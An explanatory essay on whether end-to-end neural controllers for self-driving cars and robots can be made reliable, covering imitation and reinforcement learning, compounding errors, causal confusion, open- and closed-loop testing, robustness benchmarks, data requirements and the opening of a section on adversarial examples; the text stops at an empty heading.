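# Can end-to-end neural networks be made reliable enough for safety-critical robots? Generalisation, adversarial training and the record of self-driving vehicles

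## What end-to-end control is and what safety-critical work demands

An end-to-end controller is a neural network that turns raw sensor readings into instructions for movement, with little or no hand-written logic in between. It takes in camera images, and sometimes radar or laser measurements, and outputs a steering angle, a braking command, a set of joint positions for a robot arm, or a short path for the machine to follow. In the older modular approach, engineers divide the system into stages and build each one separately: perception finds the cars and pedestrians, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into pedal and wheel commands. In an end-to-end controller, training determines most of how this work is divided.

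Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about whether such a controller can be reliable enough to trust with lives. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that "pure end-to-end systems" could not reach the company's safety standard in a service as large as Waymo's. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building their cars around end-to-end networks. Each company has a commercial interest in its position, since the standards Waymo recommends favour a firm with 15 years of testing, and its rivals depend on there being a quicker route. The disagreement is also partly about measurement and definitions. People who train networks and people who certify dangerous machines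 measure reliability on different scales, and "end-to-end" has several meanings, so two engineers can argue about the term while describing much the same car.

### Learning from demonstrations, then from reward

Training usually starts with recordings of a human driver, which pair the sensor readings at each moment, s, with the driver's action, a. The network is a function π with many adjustable weights, θ, and it computes an action π_θ(s) for any s. A loss function ℓ measures how far that action is from the driver's. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a) over the recorded data. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, call this behaviour cloning and treat it as ordinary supervised learning applied to driving.

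The training program searches for good weights by gradient descent. For a batch of examples, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights θ become θ − η∇L, where ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η sets the step size. The program repeats this until the loss stops falling.

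A network from the chip company NVIDIA is a simple example of the procedure. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted three cameras behind a windshield and read the steering angle from the car's internal data bus. They stored it as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight is recorded as zero rather than infinity. They trained the network's roughly 250,000 weights on about 72 hours of recorded driving, using the mean squared difference between the network's 1/r and the driver's as the loss. The training data did not label road edges, but the network's early layers came to respond to them because doing so lowered the steering error.

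Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. A network trained on these recordings that makes a small error soon reaches positions it has hardly seen, makes larger errors there, and leaves the road. Chen and colleagues list this problem, called covariate shift, among the basic weaknesses of imitation. The NVIDIA group created the missing examples by treating images from left and right cameras as views from a car that had strayed, and labelling each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. This method works only for the kinds of straying that someone has thought of. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early trial in which a small wheeled robot drove a few tens of metres along a bicycle path and then wandered off. The researchers suspected that the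 network could recover from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction. When they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

Reinforcement learning trains a network with a score instead of a driver's example. The network acts, almost always in a simulator, and receives a number at each step, such as a small reward for progress or a large penalty for a collision. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total. The network can therefore discover behaviour that no driver demonstrated, including how to recover from dangerous situations, but it has to encounter those situations to learn this, and it needs far more data than imitation does. When Chen and colleagues wrote, no one had reported a driving network trained purely by reinforcement that could compete with one trained by imitation. They thought this was probably because reward is too weak a signal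 to train deep vision layers from scratch. They also warned that the simple rewards then in use could encourage risky driving.

Developers now tend to train a network by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation as a way to get the network started on normal driving, and reinforcement learning as a way to improve its safety margins, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.

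### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

The idea is nearly forty years old. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN, a network with a single hidden layer of 29 units that took input from a video camera and a laser range finder and chose one of 45 steering directions. His paper *ALVINN* reports that, after training on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, the network steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wood, in sunshine, at half a metre per second. Training took half an hour, whereas colleagues who wrote image-processing code by hand had needed many months to reach a similar level, although their system drove the same course twice as fast. Pomerleau already saw that a network learning from a human driver would also need examples of recovery from mistakes. He also saw that at a fork ALVINN might output both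 branches at once and swing between them.

NVIDIA's 2016 network had the same basic design as ALVINN, but with much more data and computing power. By 2020 the group's best version, using a single camera and no map, steered about 500 km on highways between human takeovers, compared with about 10 km for early versions. It also produced a path for the car to follow instead of a steering angle, because the same angle sends different cars along different paths.

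Around 2021 researchers began to build systems such as UniAD, which keep recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but train them together to improve the final plan. More recently developers have turned to vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that take images and an instruction and output a robot's actions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes two models from NVIDIA: Alpamayo, a driving model with about 10 billion parameters, some 40,000 times as many as the 2016 network had, and GR00T, a general model that developers can adapt to particular humanoid robots. Xu and colleagues expect vision-language-action models to adapt better to new surroundings because of their broad pretraining, but say their unsolved problems include hallucination, slow computation and a loose link between verbal reasoning and precise control.

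### Three meanings of "end-to-end"

Control systems for cars differ in three properties that can occur separately. Placing each car on a single scale, from a single network to a fully modular system, combines these properties, so the scale is useful only up to a point.

One is joint training. Chen and colleagues define end-to-end driving systems as "fully differentiable programs" that take raw sensor data and produce a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that the error in the final output can pass back through every part of the system and adjust all of it at once. In a conventional modular system, the perception stage might be tuned to find as many objects as possible, whether or not they matter for driving. Chen and colleagues add that joint training does not imply a black box.

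End-to-end systems differ in how opaque they are. *UniAD* and similar models are trained jointly but still output detected objects and predicted movements that an engineer can inspect. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) separates these modular end-to-end methods from monolithic ones, which go straight from sensor data to a plan, and notes that without explicit predictions it is hard to assess a model's reasoning in unusual cases. But with monolithic methods nobody has to label the intermediate steps, so the training data can grow faster.

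The remaining property is that no separate component checks the output. A jointly trained, wholly opaque network can still send its commands through a runtime guard, a component that can block or replace them. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a design of this kind around Alpamayo, in which a conventional rule-based stack runs beside the network and an evaluator switches control to that stack when confidence drops. Such a design is a compound system, which combines learned networks with explicit structure and separate checks.

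A jointly trained network can still have guardrails around it, which matters for much of the public argument. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a foundation model trained end-to-end controls Waymo's fleet. That is consistent with Thirumalai's remark if by "pure" he meant a network without enough guardrails, which is how Axios presents Waymo's complaint. Even the classic demonstrations were less purely end-to-end than their reputation suggests. In NVIDIA's 2016 car, the network steered, the factory cruise control set the speed, and a safety driver was ready to take over. In the 2020 version, a navigation system outside the network chose among seven candidate paths, and a separate controller followed the chosen path. A good safety record may therefore reflect both the network and its guardrails, and a bad laboratory result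 from a network without guardrails does not settle whether joint training itself is safe.

### Why safety engineers count failures per hour

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include cars, surgical robots and flight controls. No such system is free of risk. The committee treats risk as a combination of the frequency and severity of harm, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. By the measure the report cites, commercial jets had 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would be on a flight that had a fatal accident about once every 25,000 years on average.

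Accuracy, the usual measure in machine learning, is a poor guide to risk in this sense. It is the share of test cases that a network gets right, so it doesn't measure how often failures occur over time. It also depends on which cases are tested, and it counts harmless and fatal errors alike. Engineers therefore prefer failures per hour of operation, or per mile on the road, counted separately by severity.

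How dangerous a controller is depends on how its errors are spread over time, as well as on how many it makes. Suppose that a controller makes ten decisions a second and that 99.99% of them are right. In ten hours of driving, it makes 360,000 decisions, of which about 36 are wrong. If the errors occur singly, a car at 100 km/h travels less than three metres before the next decision corrects each one, and the passengers may notice nothing. If all 36 occur in a row, the controller fails for 3.6 seconds, during which the car travels 100 metres.

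A rough formula keeps the pieces apart:

harmful failures per hour = (N × p ÷ L) × q

N is the number of decisions per hour, p the chance that a decision is wrong, L the average number of wrong decisions in an unbroken run, and q the share of runs that end in harm. With runs averaging 36 wrong decisions, the controller above has one run every ten hours. A common target for the most critical equipment is one harmful event in a billion hours, which would require that no more than one run in a hundred million end in harm. Longer runs are fewer, but each is more likely to end in harm, so q rises with L. Wrong decisions probably do come in runs, because successive camera images are nearly identical and a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too.

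On new simulated images, the early end-to-end system ALVINN came within two steps of the correct turn only about 90% of the time, but it could still follow its path through the wood, presumably because many errors were small or brief. The 2016 NVIDIA car drove itself "approximately 98% of the time" on a typical trip, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, its developers counted each human intervention as six seconds. If the same held on the road, 98% would mean a takeover every five minutes.

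### Average performance, rare situations and deliberate attack

A failure rate is an average over the hours a machine happened to run. It measures how well the controller does on ordinary days, and with enough driving one can estimate it by counting failures.

How the controller behaves in situations that are individually rare is a separate question. Driving has a long tail of these, with so many kinds that a large fleet meets some of them every day, though any one kind may hardly appear in the data. Ordinary training does little to correct errors in them because it aims to reduce the average loss. If a situation makes up one example in a million, getting it completely wrong adds only a millionth of that example's loss to the average. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee,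 as saying that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineering is concerned with the worst case.

Small, ordinary changes in conditions can also cause failures. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, the NVIDIA group tuned its car on recordings of the demonstration course made in rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and when the organisers changed the fencing and banners, it failed to stay in its lanes until the group retrained it on the spot. The National Academies committee cites a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat it easily.

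Deliberate attacks are a separate problem, because an attacker can choose an input however rarely it would occur naturally. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. In one well-known case that the National Academies committee reproduces, faint changes across a photograph of a school bus made an image classifier label it an ostrich. Such inputs would almost never arise by chance, so millions of safe miles are weak evidence about how a controller would handle them. Resistance to them also does not show that a controller can cope with snow or an overturned lorry. Experiments are needed to determine whether training against attacks also helps with natural surprises.

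### A sceptical and an optimistic verdict

The National Academies committee was sceptical in its report, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It compared the 97.0% accuracy of the best image classifier it cited with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it took as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is loose, because safety standards normally state such targets as dangerous failures per hour, whereas the classifier's accuracy is a share of photographs. The formula above shows how much lies between the two. The committee's better argument, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that learned components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and that nobody can guarantee they will perform consistently across all the conditions in which they must work.

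The committee asked engineers who use learned components in dangerous machines to design systems that meet the target even though those components do not. Such systems would include additional sensors, fault detection, and networks that can report when they are uncertain. The committee's doubts are about networks without such checks, and they give little reason to reject joint training.

Nebot and Berrio Perez, roboticists at the University of Sydney, made the optimistic case in March 2026. They argue that engineers cannot write a rule for every situation on the road because the situations are endless. Training a network on millions of hours of driving from a large fleet at least exposes it to many more of them, and reinforcement learning on rare and simulated events can then take it beyond the human habits it first copied. They say such models are replacing modular pipelines as the industry's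 main strategy, and they expect wide commercial use in 2026 and 2027.

Commercial success is not evidence of safety, however, and much of the use they describe is supervised driving, in which a person watches the road and must be ready to take over. The resulting safety record therefore reflects the driver and the network together. Nebot and Berrio Perez accept this and call Tesla's published crash comparison indicative, not definitive. They also regard NVIDIA's rule-based fallback as a pragmatic way to introduce the technology. Xu and colleagues, also hopeful about end-to-end training, write that imitation alone cannot enforce long-term safety when conditions change, and that reinforcement learning used directly for driving needs guardrails. The two camps thus agree more about guards than their slogans suggest, but they still dispute how much of the required reliability training can supply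 and how much has to come from outside the network.

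## Testing whether a learned controller works outside its training data

A network can match its training examples closely and still fail in use because of distribution shift, the difference between the situations it was trained on and those it encounters. An end-to-end controller causes some of this shift itself, since each action affects what its cameras record next. Critics add that it may learn to rely on the wrong features of a scene, and that nobody can collect enough data to make it reliable in every situation. Each objection describes a mechanism that experimenters can test for separately.

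### Small errors that compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much damage small errors can do when a controller has learned only from an expert's driving. Suppose the controller makes T decisions in a row, and that it decides wrongly in a share ε of the situations an expert's driving leads to. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, it would make Tε mistakes on average.

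On a road they do have an effect. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the chances of a mistake at each step while the car is still where an expert might have taken it. Their average is ε, so they add up to Tε. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong as well. A mistake then costs all the steps that remain, which is never more than T. Hence:

expected extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T T = T × Tε = T²ε

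With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is an average of 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others. A controller would reach 10 if the mistakes counted in its error rate all fell on the first step. If they are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about 5, because roughly one run in ten goes wrong, on average halfway through, and never recovers. At ten decisions a second, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving. After 100 seconds, the bound equals the number of steps, so it no longer rules out a controller that is wrong at every step.

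The standard repair is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A controller trained by ordinary imitation drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. A new controller is trained on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The training data then include situations that the controller's own mistakes lead to. The bound becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T, but if one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better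 than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With ordinary imitation, more laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, a controller trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because its teacher always jumped from some distance away and so gave no examples of what to do right beside one.

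Later theorists have disagreed about how general the problem is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic growth if the expert is consistent, a single network makes every decision and can represent the expert exactly, and the loss is based on the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. The amount of data needed then grows only linearly with the length of the task, and querying the expert brings no further gain in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already shown that DAgger cannot beat plain imitation in the worst case. The kart experiment does not contradict either result, because its controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which could hardly represent a human driver exactly, and most of its mistakes were recoverable.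 Foster and colleagues think that querying an expert probably does help in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

A robot command such as a steering angle is a continuous number, so a network can come close to the expert's choice but almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. An error that grows by 5% a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data. Any smooth, deterministic controller that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. In the paper's simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than every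 learned controller.

The same theory points to remedies that many robot builders already use. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that in a stable system, the controller only needs to commit to a sufficiently long sequence of actions before using new observations. A robot arm is usually stable in this sense, because a fast low-level controller holds it to the commanded position. A car does not return to its lane by itself, so it needs their other remedy, which is to add small random disturbances while the expert drives and record the corrections. NVIDIA's shifted and rotated camera images served much the same purpose. Neither remedy requires the expert to label the learner's mistakes repeatedly.

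To test whether small errors compound, an engineer can measure the controller's error on the expert's recordings, then let it drive for increasing lengths of time and measure how far it strays. If that distance grows much faster than the length of the run, the errors are compounding. Starting some runs with the car off-centre or at an angle shows whether the controller can recover.

### Learning the wrong cue

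A controller can also learn to copy its teacher's actions by relying on the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two networks trained on the same recorded drives. One gets images of the whole windscreen and dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

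Ordinary validation, which checks a network on recordings held back from training, cannot catch this mistake because the light predicts braking just as well in those recordings. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the network's inputs in simple control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two otherwise identical networks, only one of which saw the car's recent path. That network had the better validation score (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average), although the number of collisions varied widely between runs.

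One common cue of this kind in recorded driving is that a stationary car usually remains stationary a moment later. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that networks given the car's speed as an input learned this pattern, so they stopped at a red light and then failed to set off again. The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving from a single town. The share of runs that ended with a stuck car rose with the amount of data, because more of the same driving strengthened the false pattern without adding much variety. In most settings, 10 hours gave the best driving.

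They reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues for when to move or stop. In a new town with new weather and no traffic, the share of successful runs rose from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck. De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. They trained one network to work with many subsets of its inputs hidden, then found which subset to hide by asking an expert about a few situations where the versions disagreed, or by letting each version drive and comparing the scores. The expert method needed far fewer answers than DAgger did.

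*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups the stuck car with policies that repeat their last action and robots that ignore their instructions, and calls these errors a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. No remedy has yet removed all of them, and each has needed either its own fix or resource-intensive queries to an expert. In the setting the paper analyses, copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so more data cannot reduce the copying.

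### Why scores on recorded drives mislead

An open-loop test compares a controller's output with a recording of what a human driver did. The output has no effect on what happens next, so the test cannot reveal compounding errors. A controller can also score well by relying on the wrong cues. Until recently, most research on end-to-end driving relied on such tests, especially on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore.

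Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a network that received no sensor data about the road. Its 21 input numbers gave the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its predicted path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's over the next three seconds, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, one of the best camera-based systems. Its predicted paths hit recorded objects slightly more often than VAD's, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases among 4,819. Part of the network's accuracy came from the command, which the standard procedure derived from where the car actually went in the following three seconds. Without the command, its error was 0.35 metres.

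The past path was also a questionable input, because a human driver had produced it. Li, Yu and colleagues removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), and their network still matched the best camera-based systems without using any camera images. They found that in 73.9% of the data the car was driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually right. They also tested VAD, which does use cameras, and found that its plans depended mostly on its speed reading. When they gave it blank images, it stopped detecting anything, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its speed reading to 100 metres per second, it planned absurd paths.

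Li and colleagues also counted how often each planned path crossed the edge of the road. The blind network's paths did so in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the version of UniAD that also used the car's speed. A better measure can therefore expose some of the weakness using recordings alone. Recordings also contain real sensor data and real traffic, which simulators reproduce imperfectly. Blanking the cameras or altering the speed reading is an easy way to test whether a network relies on the wrong cues. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tests its own driving network by adding disturbances of several strengths to the speed reading, on nuScenes and two newer benchmarks, NAVSIM and the closed-loop Bench2Drive.

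### Running a closed-loop test

In a closed-loop test, the controller's output moves the car, which affects the next camera image. The NoCrash benchmark, which Codevilla and colleagues built in the CARLA driving simulator, is a useful model for such tests. The researchers kept one town and two kinds of weather out of the training data. Each task had 25 routes, which they ran in empty streets, ordinary traffic and dense traffic. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination in time without a significant collision. An earlier CARLA benchmark let cars continue after a crash and counted a run as successful if they eventually arrived.

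The best network completed 97% of runs in the familiar town when the streets were empty, and 90% when both town and weather were new. In dense traffic it completed 42% in familiar conditions and 24% in new ones. Adding dense traffic therefore reduced the completion rate much more than changing the town and weather did. Two more modular systems, which divided the task into partly separate stages, did worse, completing 10% and 14% of runs in dense traffic in the new town. All of these networks were small by present standards, so the results are a poor guide to what a driving model can do today.

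The same experiment showed that one training run is not enough to judge a method. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Success rates in dense traffic differed by up to 42 percentage points. One network tended to hit other cars, while another tended to stop for no reason. If a developer reports only the best of several networks, the result is partly due to luck, and a network that performed well in testing may behave differently after retraining.

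A good closed-loop test also has to show what caused a failure. The tester changes one thing at a time, such as the light or the delay before a command takes effect, and pairs each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task from the same starting point. Testing each change at several strengths shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of these pairs, but a controller may succeed or fail because of features that exist only in the simulator, so testers have to repeat some of the runs with a real vehicle on a closed track.

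### Robot models under changed conditions

Researchers have applied this method most thoroughly to vision-language-action models that control simulated robot arms. They usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of household tasks such as moving a bowl. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the best models now score so close to the maximum on the original benchmark that it hardly separates them.

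*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore varied seven aspects of the tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes of viewpoint or starting position cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. When the scenes are few and familiar, a model can infer the task from the picture, which is another case of causal confusion that an average score conceals.

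Models have improved quickly on this test. By May 2026, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* reported 69.7% success with changed viewpoints, 66.0% with changed starting positions and 98.3% with changed lighting. Its model outputs each movement relative to the camera's view rather than in fixed room coordinates, so a new viewpoint alters the required output less. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) made a model much less sensitive to visual changes, but did not fix its weaknesses with language and starting position. Each design targeted a particular kind of change, and its gains did not carry over fully to other kinds.

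A newer test covers more of the ways equipment goes wrong. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, 93,800 runs in total. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. The ranking also changed, and GR00T and AVA-VLA, which both scored 95% without disturbances, scored 57% and 50% with them. The table shows what share of its normal success rate a model kept under five of the disturbances.

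| Disturbance | Average share of normal success kept | Lowest and highest of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the camera view blocked | 33% | 23% to 44% |
| Wrong reading of the hand's position | 39% | 29% to 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% to 69% |
| Delay before commands take effect | 48% | 42% to 59% |
| Irrelevant text added to the instruction | 49% | 0.4% to 72% |

Some of these losses are unavoidable, since no controller can see through an object that blocks its camera. Wide differences between models are stronger evidence of a fault in the network. Even at its mildest setting, irrelevant text reduced the success of two models almost to zero, but the other five kept 60% to 73% of theirs, so the task was still feasible. With motion blur, π0.5, the model with the best overall score, kept 67% of its success at the mild setting, 36% at the medium one and 0.5% at the strongest,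 so testing only mild blur would have missed the near-total failure.

The tests provide little direct evidence about cars. They used simulated robot arms, and most of the models had been adapted to a small benchmark, which may have narrowed what they learned in pretraining. But they show that a high score under familiar conditions, even in closed loop, is weak evidence of how a controller will perform when conditions change.

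### How much data would be enough

Another argument against end-to-end training is that it needs too much data to reach the reliability that driving requires. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, made this argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). They start with the amount of data needed to check a finished system. If the system fails on a share 2ε of inputs, a tester sees the first failure after about 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples, the tester can't tell whether the failure rate is 2ε or an acceptable ε. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion therefore takes roughly a billion examples, and training the system probably takes many more.

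Splitting the system into parts can reduce this cost. Suppose that an accident happens only if several parts fail together, for example if a camera system and a radar system both miss the same car. Each part needs to be only moderately reliable, and engineers can test it separately. If T parts have failure rates p₁ to p_T, and the failure of some makes the failure of the next at most c times as likely, then:

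chance that all fail ≤ c^T × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of three parts that each fail about once in a million inputs. With c equal to 1.1, the chance that all three fail together is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples in which no part fails would support this figure with 95% confidence, while testing it directly would take around 10¹⁸ examples.

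The saving depends almost entirely on c. If the camera misses a car in one out of ten cases where the radar has missed it, c is 100,000, and the two together fail once in ten million inputs instead of about once in a trillion. Measuring c is no easier than the original problem, because confirming that the camera hardly ever fails when the radar does requires about a million radar failures, which takes a trillion examples. The paper defends its assumption by noting that rare types of vehicle appear more often at the roadside than directly ahead, and that nearby cars are easier to detect. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but an unusual vehicle can also be directly ahead, such as an overturned lorry across the lane.

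The formula is also more about redundancy than training. When perception feeds planning, a failure in either stage can cause an accident, so the risks add up instead of multiplying. The formula could apply to two end-to-end networks with different sensors if their failures were sufficiently independent. The argument is thus a better case for separate checks on a controller than against training it as a whole. A further term, assumed to be close to zero, covers accidents that happen even though every part has worked properly. It would include accidents in situations that nobody thought to build a part for.

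Recent theory is mixed on whether labelled intermediate steps reduce the examples or computation needed for training. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied programs that produce a chain of symbols and learn from either the whole chain or only the final symbol. The number of examples needed does not depend on the chain's length when the program learns from the whole chain. When it learns from only the final symbol, the number can stay constant or grow with length at almost any rate up to linear. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that learning from final answers can also be computationally hard even when learning each step is easy. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) describes cases in which the final answer is easier to learn than the steps.

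None of this work is about driving, but it supports the claim that intermediate labels often help, sometimes a great deal, which is a modest version of the 2016 argument. Intermediate labels can also be used with joint training, as UniAD shows.

### What larger models add, and whether it reaches rare cases

Much of the evidence against end-to-end controllers comes from small networks that learned by imitation from narrow data. Large driving models differ from these networks in ways that are relevant to each mechanism. Reinforcement learning trains a controller on the results of its own mistakes, as DAgger does, and penalises it when relying on a wrong cue leads to a crash. A model pretrained on images and text from the internet has probably seen horses on roads, flooded streets and burning vehicles that no driving log contains. More data failed to help in Codevilla's experiment partly because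 it all came from one simulated town, whereas a worldwide fleet collects data from many places.

Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that large driving models now respond sensibly to roadworks, emergency vehicles and odd behaviour by pedestrians without having been programmed to do so. Each time a supervising driver takes over, a car in a fleet can also send back data from the moments before, so developers do not have to search through ordinary driving for useful examples. NVIDIA's highway network came to drive about fifty times as far between takeovers, which shows that more data and better training can bring large gains even without a large pretrained model.

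Such gains are averages, however, and may not extend to rare cases. Four engineers at the supplier Bosch explain why the gap is hard to close in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). Nobody can list every relevant property of the places where a car will drive, any dataset is a finite sample of them, and the world keeps changing. When electric scooters appeared, for example, detectors trained on older data would generally have classed their riders as pedestrians. The engineers also point out that the distribution of driving situations may have a heavy tail, meaning that rare situations are together too likely to ignore.

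When unusual situations have a heavy-tailed distribution, collecting more driving data is a slow way to cover them. Suppose, as a simple model, that the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. After N hours of driving, a fleet will have met roughly the √N most common kinds, and the share of unusual situations that are of new kinds will be proportional to 1/√N. A hundred times as much driving cuts this share only to a tenth, and cutting it to a thousandth takes a million times as much. The developer would see steady improvement throughout, while a growing share of the remaining failures would occur in kinds of situations the fleet had never met.

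This calculation assumes that a controller must be trained on each kind of situation before it can handle it, which supporters of large pretrained models deny. A model that could combine what it had learned about fire engines and fallen trees to cope with a fallen tree on a fire engine would need far fewer examples than the calculation implies. The robot tests suggest that this kind of transfer is real but incomplete. The success rates of models with broad pretraining still fell by a third or more under disturbances. In some models, the part that chooses actions had learned to work without the language knowledge gained in pretraining, so that knowledge did not help.

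Developers could test whether more data on other situations makes a controller safer in rare ones it has never seen. They would remove every example of one kind of situation, such as encounters with emergency vehicles, from the driving data and train models on increasing amounts of the rest. Each model would then drive in closed loop through the missing situations, with several random seeds. If failures there fell as fast as failures in ordinary traffic, the added data would be helping in the rare situations too. If only the ordinary failures fell, developers would have to seek out or simulate the rare situations, or rely on checks outside the network.

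## Searching for failures with adversarial examples

When testers change the light or the camera angle, they find only the failures they thought to look for. An adversarial attack automates the search with a program that slightly alters the controller's input, calculates how the output changes, and repeats this until the controller fails or no permitted changes remain.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which is also the source of the school bus that a classifier took for an ostrich. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network. One small network misread every handwritten digit it had been trained on when each image was altered, typically by 0.058 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.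 Random noise about five times as strong made it misread only 5% of them. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples lie in improbable "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits.

Later tests usually fix an attack budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any one input value. If f is the network, x an image and y the right answer, an adversarial example is an altered image x + η for which f(x + η) ≠ y, although no element of η exceeds ε in magnitude. According to *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), people generally overlook changes of up to 8 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, or take them for noise. A steering network doesn't output a label, so its testers must choose their own criterion for failure, such as an error large enough to take the car out of its lane.

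### Why small changes add up

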